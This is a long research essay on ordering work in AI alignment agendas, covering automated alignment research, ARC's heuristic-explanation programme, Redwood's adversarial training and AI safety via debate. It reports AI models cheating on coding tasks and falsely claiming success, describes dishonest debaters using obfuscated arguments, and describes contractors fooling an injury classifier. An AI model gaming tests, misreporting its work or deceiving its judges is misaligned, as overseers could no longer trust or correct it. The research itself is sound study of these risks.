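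An alignment researcher who compared alignment to P versus NP said that many people had worked directly on how to align an AI's values and realised they weren't ready to write down a solution. They then moved to problems that might yield some progress on the hard part, without a complete path to solving it. The reply was that alignment may well be easier than P versus NP, and that there still wasn't a good explanation of what its hard part is. Researchers could do much more to find out how hard it is.

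The reply is persuasive because complexity theorists, unlike alignment researchers, can prove that a direct method fails, and sometimes that a related question bears on the main one. For example, proving that some problem with quickly checkable solutions needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial would settle P versus NP. An alignment researcher who moves to a related problem usually has only a hunch that it will help. The comparison therefore supports moving away from C after a direct attempt has failed for a reason that is understood, but it gives much less support to a team that has never attempted C directly.

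The related problem doesn't have to look easier. A commenter on *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* pointed to what the mathematician George Pólya called the inventor's paradox, that a more ambitious plan can have a better chance of success. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 99 one at a time is tedious, but a general method for such sums, pairing 1 with 99, 2 with 98 and so on, gives the answer almost immediately.

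### Leaving the hard part to AI systems

Another reason to put C last is that AI systems may soon be able to do it more cheaply than people can. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this plan before criticising it. In this version, researchers build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, and check that the agents aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own. The agents help gather evidence about whether the next generation is safe, that generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the research each time. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents are better than them at every relevant task.

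The plan in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* starts with the easier work because people can check it. The talk is most optimistic about research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate, and hopes to use it to help automate the remaining, more conceptual research. This is the argument that A makes C easier, applied to the whole field.

Agents are already good at some of the easier work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a much weaker model taught a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score was how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance the training closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best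 method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding, but it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports using agents to reduce ten faults that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. It compares their methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of those faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the researchers' guidance didn't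 seem to help.

Neither experiment shows that agents can do the hard part. Chen and colleagues chose faults for which a benchmark could measure whether a fix worked, and contrasted them with problems like eliciting latent knowledge. Another version of their report has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Anthropic also picked a problem with a single objective measure of success. It hopes that better ways of learning from a weak teacher could help train agents to judge research that has no such measure. However, Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress so far on training agents for work that people judge badly.

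Fast agents can change the order even if they never work on C. If they could settle A in less than 2.25 months, A's probability of failure per month of work would be higher than C's, and A should come first. But the order would then hardly matter. If A took 1.2 months and B took 0.6, the expected work would be 12.8 months with A before C and 13.4 months with A after C, nearly all of it on C. If the agents need little supervision, the people on the team should work on C in the meantime.

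Waiting for agents that can do C is riskier. Suppose tools that make work on C six times faster might arrive in month 18. A team that does B and A first would reach C just as the tools arrived and finish it in three months. A team that does B and then C would have done 12 of C's 18 months of work by then, but the tools would still speed up the rest.

| Order | Expected months if the tools arrive | Expected months if they don't |
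| --- | --- | --- |
| B-A-C | 16.3 | 25.7 |
| B-C-A | 16.8 | 20.3 |

Leaving C until last saves half a month if the tools arrive and loses about five and a half months if they don't, so the team would have to be about 92% sure the tools will arrive to justify waiting. Even if the tools made all its earlier work on C worthless, the team would have to be 74% sure.

Wentworth objects that leaving the hard parts to AI only postpones them. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) makes a more specific objection. It begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is nonsense, and a client like that may well hire an expert who simply agrees. Wentworth thinks researchers who hand over alignment without understanding it would be in the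 same position. They couldn't improve by trial and error, because they wouldn't notice the errors. He advises anyone who hopes AI will solve the difficult parts to work on those parts now, so that they know what to ask for.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would find it no easier to convince people than someone who hadn't. The reviewer thought a cautious team could get some benefit from delegating the work to AI, but a reckless company might ask its own AI for a plan and get a reckless one.

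Bowkis and colleagues explain why checking could be unusually hard here. When agents learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. Later results expose such mistakes in most fields, but a company that wrongly believes a system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

They also cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch. But suppose C has a 20% chance of being possible, and agents always solve it if it is, report success 29% of the time if it isn't, and produce results that nobody can check. A reported success would then be genuine only 46% of the time (0.2 divided by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.29). Giving such agents the part most likely to be impossible could therefore hide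 its failure.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, takes some comfort that other fields have similar problems with checking AI's work, so there will be plenty of commercial effort to solve them. But he notes that errors in those fields may matter less, and that their solutions may come too late for alignment.

The doubtful part of the automation plan is therefore whether people can check the hard research, and a team that adopts the plan should test this early. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether non-experts can judge work on questions that experts can answer correctly. They also suggest giving agents research problems that were solved too recently for the results to be in their training data. Researchers can run both tests before any agent can do C.

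### Early successes

Finishing an easy part can also help a team keep going. In *The hard part first* (2023), the marketing writer Seth Godin recommends doing the hard part first to reduce risk, but doing it last to win people's commitment. People are bad at ignoring sunk costs, so early wins give them momentum for the hard part.

This momentum helps if C is possible and the team would otherwise give up too soon, but if C is impossible, it keeps the team working on C for longer. In his magazine column *Start With the Most Difficult Part*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis draws the opposite lesson about morale and recommends tackling the hardest part while spirits are high. He and Godin are both giving opinions from experience, and neither compares teams that started with different parts.

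A team that needs an early win can often get one without starting with A. B should come first anyway and will probably succeed within six months, and D, which takes a week, can be done even sooner. If a funder insisted on seeing A finished before paying for C, even the best order would take an expected 25.7 months of work, slightly more than the agenda's expected value when success is worth 200 months.

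Early work can also attract people to a field. A commenter pointed out to Mayer that their discussion was happening on that site only because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, had put the technical problems aside to write Harry Potter fan fiction. Mayer replied that Yudkowsky had hoped to create a dozen researchers better than himself, when it wasn't yet clear to him that the 2020s would be the critical period, and that this would have been the best thing to do if it had worked. Wentworth is less sympathetic to this reasoning, and lists building the field in the hope that someone else will solve the hard parts as the third most common way of avoiding them.

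The rewards for early success may also draw a whole field towards tractable problems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when OpenAI had about 400 employees and seven people on its scalable alignment team, says that very little research gets at the core difficulties. That is one observer's impression, and the two automation experiments are better evidence that a clear score attracts work, since the researchers chose their problems partly because they could be clearly scored. This doesn't make the choice a mistake, because Chen and colleagues also thought measurable faults were safer to automate.

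### How strong each argument has to be

The thresholds so far are for parts where failure shows up only at the end. The table adds thresholds for parts that can fail at any time, again with success worth 200 months of work.

| Reason to do A before C | Threshold if failures show only at the end | Threshold if they can show partway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing A shortens C | To under 9.3 months | No saving is enough |
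| Finishing A exposes an impossible C | At least 60% of the time | No detection rate is enough |
| Skill or momentum from A raises C's 20% chance | To over 24% | To over 26% |
| A and B are useful without C | Worth over 11 months of work | Worth over 14 months |
| There are several candidates for C | At least four | At least six |
| AI agents do A quickly | In under 2.25 months | In under 1.2 months |
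| Tools that make C six times faster may arrive in month 18 | At least 92% sure | Even certainty is not enough |

If C can fail partway through, a team that starts with it will spend only about nine months on it on average, compared with about 11 on A. Doing A first therefore can't save time overall, even if it makes C quicker. Starting with A makes sense only if the team believes that A will make it more likely to solve C, that A and B are useful without C, or that something else could take C's place.

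## The Alignment Research Center: which parts came first

Almost everything ARC hopes to do depends on the ambitious idea of working out from a network's weights why it behaves as it does, instead of only watching its outputs. ARC called the reasons it hoped to find "heuristic explanations". It wanted them in order to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano's search for failure stories had led it to.

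A heuristic explanation is weaker than a proof. For example, mathematicians have long believed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A simple argument for this starts from how common primes are and treats "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" as independent. Such an argument can be wrong, and anyone can improve it by pointing out a connection it leaves out, such as that n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd. ARC wants a formal language for making such arguments about neural networks. Algorithms would write and use the explanations, and people might not understand them at all.

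The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes two main uses for them. One is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason, such as tampering with a camera. The other is low probability estimation, or working out how often a system would do something catastrophic even if nobody has ever seen it happen.

According to the overview, some of ARC's subproblems combine "conjunctively", meaning all of them must be solved, and others "disjunctively", meaning one is enough. Either use of explanations might be enough to make systems safer, but both require getting explanations in the first place. Suppose ARC has a 30% chance of getting explanations, and each use then has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 22.5%. Adding a third use with the same odds would increase this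 to 26%, while improving the chance of getting explanations to 40% would increase it to 30%. It therefore makes sense to work on explanations before their uses.

Explanations could fail in two ways. Some behaviour might have no explanation, or the explanations might exist but be too hard to find.

### Whether explanations exist

ARC believes that a trained network's performance has an explanation because of a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. His no-coincidence principle holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network does far better on its training data than a random network, which is much too unlikely to be luck, so ARC expects the trained network's structure to contain a reason.

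A principle this informal is hard to argue about. ARC formulated a precise version in 2023, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, and published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose input one can always recover from the output. Each circuit turns 3n bits of input into 3n bits of output. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

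To see why P is surprising, suppose that a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. Each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

If n is 10, there are about a million inputs, and about a thousand of them should produce an output ending in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10^(−445). Yet some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the final zeros into ones.

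The conjecture is that there is a program, called a verifier, that takes a circuit and a string of advice and accepts or rejects in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size). Every circuit with property P must have some advice of polynomial length that makes the verifier accept, and 99% of random circuits must have no such advice. The advice serves as an explanation, and the verifier checks whether it is good enough.

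The 99% matters because it allows the verifier to make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no discernible pattern. The same calculation gives a 37% chance that the circuit has P. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P, but may have no way to tell which ones do, so it will accept many that don't. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC and most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false.

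ARC discarded several earlier versions of the conjecture. One was about circuits that always output 1, but a verifier could recognise most of these by trying a few inputs, without any advice. Another was about counting triangles in a graph. According to the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, this version turned out to be true, but for an uninteresting reason.

According to the same discussion, many theoretical computer scientists think the final version is false. In ARC's experiments, small circuits with property P had very obvious structure, but large ones might not. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a further assumption would give a stronger version. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks and takes no position on whether it is true. Nobody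 seems to have settled the original.

ARC's agenda depends partly on belief in the conjecture, and ARC wrote that a disproof might cause it to "pivot to a new research direction". Yet ARC had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. There is a good reason for what looks like the mistake Mayer warns about. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit has property P by luck.

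A disproof would also be hard to find. A commenter pointed out that nobody can disprove the conjecture by describing a family of circuits and proving that they all have P, because that proof could serve as the advice. The reply was that an indirect disproof might still be possible. A team could therefore work for years without an answer, whether the conjecture is true or false. ARC thought it more realistic to look for a specific verifier that seems to work, even if nobody could prove that it does.

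### A target that a computer can check

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains a more concrete goal that ARC set itself in 2025. The usual way to find out how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. This fails for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Random sampling would take about 10^18 runs on average to produce one catastrophe, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each from about a million runs and multiply the results.

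ARC's matching sampling principle is that, given the right explanation, analysing a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Sampling 1/ε² inputs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that matches this error in about the same time, using the network's weights and an explanation no longer than roughly the length of the weights. The estimator has to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer.

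The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that its estimates never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC has not formally defined this term, so the principle is not fully precise.

In one of ARC's examples, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, though a rough argument suggests 50%. Noticing the difference would take about 10,000 random samples. If the explanation is that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it should count the 1s among those and assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error will be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

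That advantage is modest, and ARC doesn't expect to do much better than sampling in every case. It hopes an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

The principle guarantees only that a good explanation exists. A stronger version requires an algorithm that builds the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

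Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that the agenda rests mainly on two bets. One is the no-coincidence principle, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely true. The other is that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He calls this bet much riskier and gives it less than even odds.

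### The five ingredients

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC's Michael Winer, lists what the agenda now needs:

1. mechanistic estimators for many kinds of network
2. tools that notice structure as training adds it to a network, and turn it into advice for the estimator
3. a way to deal with real-world inputs
4. something to align the system to, in the form of a mathematical function that scores outcomes
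5. mechanistic anomaly detection, which is optional

With the first four, a developer could estimate how often a system would cause a catastrophe, then train the system so that the estimate falls. Anomaly detection was one of the two main uses for explanations in 2024. Now that it is optional, fewer parts of the agenda all have to succeed.

Work on estimators is advancing fastest. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the average output, over random inputs, of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights. An MLP is a simple network in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The method describes the signals in each layer by statistics called cumulants and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network. The first cumulants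 are averages, the next are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the signals depart from a bell curve.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε² on a network of fixed depth with n units in each layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε² if the target error is small enough. The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomials to their inputs. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using a more common kind of unit, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

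The results for rare events matter more for safety. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much arithmetic as running N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. N samples would usually include no such event. ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, but this worked no better than ordinary training. The method often takes longer than sampling on real hardware because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it.

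The method also breaks down as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture an upper limit on its error that grows as a power of the depth. If the method tracks cumulants up to the third, doubling the depth raises this limit eightfold. ARC therefore set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, which hosts the competition. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, initially on random networks with eight hidden layers. Contestants may use sampling, and ARC encourages them to use AI. Phase 1 has since opened, with $50,000 in prizes.

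ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts random. The inductive step is to update the estimator each time training changes the network. ARC expects this step to be much harder, and says even the base case is incomplete.

The inductive step needs the second ingredient, tools for finding structure. In a trained network, patterns among many units can matter a great deal, so the estimator needs advice about which ones to track. Winer calls many of ARC's ideas about this "half-baked" and writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. One idea is that good advice is a compressed description of a process that could have produced the weights. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer, but had not solved even that case.

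ARC plans to collect the advice during training because a network's structure might be impossible to recover once training is finished. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless. But collecting the advice during training means that a company that wanted to build on a model it had already trained might have to train it again.

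ARC has spent very little time on the problem of real-world inputs, but Winer reports that it has gone from a problem nobody there knew how to approach to a series of limited technical questions. Analysing a network can't show how often people ask it for help with homework, so ARC would allow sampling to learn about the inputs. It would not allow sampling to learn about the network, because training has optimised the network to look good to us, and possibly to fool us. Nothing has optimised the inputs in this way, unless someone has tampered with the data.

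Winer considers the fourth ingredient, something to align to, the most neglected. A system should make the world better in its user's eventual judgement, without manipulating that judgement. He thinks ARC's tools could be used to train for this if they work at all, but that it will be years before anyone can test how. Also, few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to think about it productively.

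Winer says that no one has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic about it, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why neural networks perform well.

### Two critics who worked at ARC

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months on a work trial at ARC. In a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, he objected that ARC had based its whole plan on heuristic explanations with little evidence that they belonged there. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to base all of physics on cellular automata (simple grids of cells that change according to fixed rules), which can be interesting without being the foundation of physics. Assumptions about independence can likewise be useful without being the foundation for understanding neural networks.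 He wanted more experiments on which assumptions work in practice. For example, ARC had no guess about which ones would describe how an image classifier recognises the texture of a cat's fur.

ARC's Jacob Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and said his reply didn't fully rebut it. He set out several versions of the idea, from loose to specific. He was comfortable defending the loosest, which is to look for mathematical explanations instead of stories people can follow, but he thought ARC had spent too much time on the most specific. He also admitted that ARC and Wolfram would look alike to many outsiders.

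Vaintrob partly changed his mind in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025). He had thought that ARC was conflating two unrelated things, logical proof and statistical estimation, but a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped him see how the no-coincidence principle connects them. If a circuit does something that a random function almost never would, fully explaining why may require both a proof about some of its parts and statistics about the rest. He still expected any very general version of the principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a pattern. He advised ARC to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems.

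ARC's later work on random networks is closer to what he asked for, and its plan to watch training is a response to the problem with cryptography. Neither shows that one theory can cover every network.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised an objection that bears more directly on the order of work. He noticed that his colleagues often put off the hardest questions until after they had solved the problem of "empirical regularities". These are facts that a network has learned from data, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Nothing inside the network explains why such facts are true, so an explanation of the network should be allowed to assume them. But an explanation that assumed the system behaves well when asked would be useless, because the good behaviour might be a pretence. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which regularities an explanation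 may assume, and feared that the project was most likely to fail on this problem.

He also thought ARC was avoiding the question. It was studying networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, where every fact is mathematical and the problem doesn't arise. He would be very impressed by a method that could explain several networks trained on different tasks, but less impressed by one that worked on only one. He used to compare the project to a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York. By the time he left, he gave the ambitious agenda roughly a 0% chance of success, while his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

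One of his former colleagues at first hoped that ARC could reach a useful intermediate goal without solving this problem, but on further thought agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it. The colleague still thought the problem would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation, and suggested doing some work on both in parallel.

Christiano gave a bolder reply in 2026. ARC had once considered treating some mathematical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as unexplained. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to take only facts about the data for granted. It should be able to estimate how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of beating a particular opponent more accurately than it could by playing out games. If ARC fails, Christiano wrote, it won't be able to attribute the failure to empirical regularities.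 He acknowledged that the change makes the early steps more ambitious, but he thinks it makes the later ones more plausible.

### Learning quickly or putting off the doubtful part

ARC may have ordered its work to learn as much as possible as soon as possible. Random networks offer a clear measure of success, and outsiders can work on them without understanding the whole agenda. The later ingredients depend on explanations, and most would be hard to test without any. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably fail even on networks in well-defined computational settings. If he is right, ARC can discover most of the serious problems without using real-world data.

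He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If it fails, he sees a significant probability of finding out within 6–12 months. Suppose "significant" means one-half. ARC would then have a 45% chance of learning within a year that the agenda has failed, or about 0.04 per month of work, which is almost the same as the figure for Part C of the three-part example. If a year passed without such news, the chance of success would rise to about 18%.

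One can also read the order as a series of retreats from the doubtful part. An earlier ARC study estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in small language models. Its method beat simple sampling but not methods that search for inputs likely to cause the rare behaviour. ARC's clearest successes since then have been on random networks, which have learned nothing. The estimators for these networks need no advice, so the successes hardly test whether ARC can find explanations for trained networks, a bet Christiano considers much riskier.

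Suppose there is a 40% chance that finding such explanations is tractable, and that ARC had a 95% chance of beating sampling on random networks if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. ARC's success should then raise the 40% only to 44%. A failure would have lowered it to 14%, so the attempt did test tractability, but ARC was likely to succeed either way.

If ARC's methods for trained networks have to start from a good estimate for a random network, at least some of the work on random networks was necessary. The contest might go further than the next step requires, but it mostly uses other people's time, and ARC's own researchers can work on trained networks while it runs.

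ARC's order is easiest to defend for the ingredients it has left until last. Until someone can state what anomaly detection means, working on it full-time would probably teach ARC little. It is less clear whether real-world data should wait, because Matolcsi expects the agenda to fail there and Christiano doesn't. Christiano says ARC could test its ideas about data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. A small test before then, if anyone can design one, would help show which of them is right.

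Christiano's estimates also leave plenty of doubt about the later steps. If explanations almost certainly exist and there is a 40% chance that finding them is tractable, then an overall 10% chance of success implies about a one-in-four chance that everything else works out. Some of that doubt must be about whether ARC will finish in time, which reordering the work cannot remove. The rest is a reason not to treat success in explaining networks as nearly completing the agenda.

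The case is weakest for tools that find structure. They are the doubtful part that ARC can already attempt, and the part where it has the fewest results. Winer writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". A good example would be a small trained network for which advice collected during training lets an estimator beat sampling. Ideally the same method would then work on a second network trained for a different task, as Matolcsi asked. ARC could decide now how long it is willing to go without such a result, and it shouldn't extend that limit because of another improvement on random networks.

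## Adversarial training and debate: doubtful parts tested early

ARC has spent most of its effort on estimators, although other parts of its agenda are more doubtful. Christiano also helped start two lines of research, adversarial training and debate, in which researchers ran experiments on a doubtful part before anyone built the rest. In adversarial training, people look for inputs that make an AI system fail and then train the system on them.

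Adversarial training and debate could be parts of a single agenda. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview with the leader of the adversarial training project, discusses alignment as a combination of scalable oversight, which means judging work too hard for people to judge unaided, and avoiding catastrophes. Debate is an attempt at scalable oversight, and adversarial training is an attempt to avoid catastrophes.

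### A story generator that must never injure anyone

If a single failure could be catastrophic, a system that behaves well on average isn't good enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether adversarial training could make a system reliable enough for such uses. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood's first attempt, which Christiano had proposed. The system was given three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which no character was injured. The team hoped for a system that never failed, as far as they could tell.

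One language model wrote the continuations. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated how likely each one was to contain an injury, and the system threw out any rated above about 0.2%. This also threw out about a quarter of harmless passages, but the system could generate another, and people liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones.

The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages of fan fiction, then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier wrongly rated as safe. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of the chance of injury. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples.

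| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed, out of 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |

Contractors therefore needed about twice as long to fool the classifier, but they could still do it in under an hour. The apparent lack of improvement in the last row is weak evidence, because halving the failure rate would have reduced the expected number of misses only from two to one. Even this test required contractors to label about 100,000 passages, each at least twice, because only 2.4% of random passages contained an injury.

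### Whether the project tested the doubtful part

The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was below the cut-off. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was.

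However, the team didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work, because its own choices might explain the result. It had asked contractors to get the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had cut a throat the day before. It also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat the same tricks.

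A bigger problem was that the task didn't test the doubtful part of adversarial training, which is whether people can find the situations in which a capable system would deliberately do something catastrophic. Redwood's classifier failed because it didn't understand the stories. A larger model would have understood more of them, but, as the team pointed out, using one would have taught them little about alignment.

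The task was therefore a stand-in for the doubtful part. It was harder than the real problem in that a small model had to understand every way of describing an injury, whereas a system capable of an elaborate catastrophe should at least understand what it is doing. But the classifier wasn't trying to hide its failures, and people can usually recognise an injury when they read about one, which made the task easier. Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can detect any catastrophe during training. With systems more capable than people, something like debate would have to make that assumption true.

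Failure on such a task is weak evidence about the real problem. Suppose a team thinks adversarial training has a 40% chance of eventually preventing catastrophes. The team also thinks a first attempt at the story task has a 20% chance of success if adversarial training can work and a 10% chance if it can't. A failed first attempt should then lower the team's 40% estimate only to 37%.

The project took 12 authors and many months of contractors' work. Redwood's team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent catastrophes, but moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, so that the team could learn faster. It also suggested a better version of the story task, which would count only vividly described injuries and train the story generator itself. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and any failures would come from a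 model's ability to describe injuries. These changes would have meant more or less starting again.

In a later discussion, someone who defended the project's ambition recalled that it had two difficult goals: to withstand attacks of any kind and to prevent a failure that only people could recognise. They said Redwood cared mostly about the first and had included the second somewhat arbitrarily. If so, the team could have made the test easier to run and interpret by leaving out the second goal.

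### Why debate needs honest arguments to win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, says Alaska while the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the debate by checking how long the express service takes, without comparing the two places overall.

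Debate training rewards whichever system wins, so it teaches honesty only if honest arguments win. The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

There is also a mathematical argument for optimism about debate. Suppose Alice lies about how many primes there are below a billion. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 steps only one number is left for the judge to check. More generally, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

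But perfect play requires Bob to know which half contains the error. The proof assumed this doubtful part, and the paper's experiment didn't test it. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, and a classifier that saw only six pixels had to name the digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 89%. This was encouraging, but the debaters could show only real pixels, so neither could build a long argument with a mistake hidden inside it.

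### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

In 2018 language models weren't good enough to debate in words, so researchers at OpenAI used people instead. This resembles Steinhardt's trick of faking every component except the doubtful one. In the second half of 2019, experts stood in for the AI systems, one of them deliberately defending a wrong answer, and people who knew less about the subject judged the debates. The questions were physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

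At first, debates didn't work reliably even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions, so the team made each round focus on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. For example, one could claim that there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. This counts 5 twice, but each half of the argument is true under some meaning of "between". The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that doesn't know which claim is in dispute. In the human experiments, a teammate could play the copy.

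After dealing with these tricks, the team ran into one it couldn't fix. Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being too hard. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the claims, and almost every claim the judge checks will be true.

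Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why nobody should expect to find the flaw. But they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and those were much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but identifying it requires finding out whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

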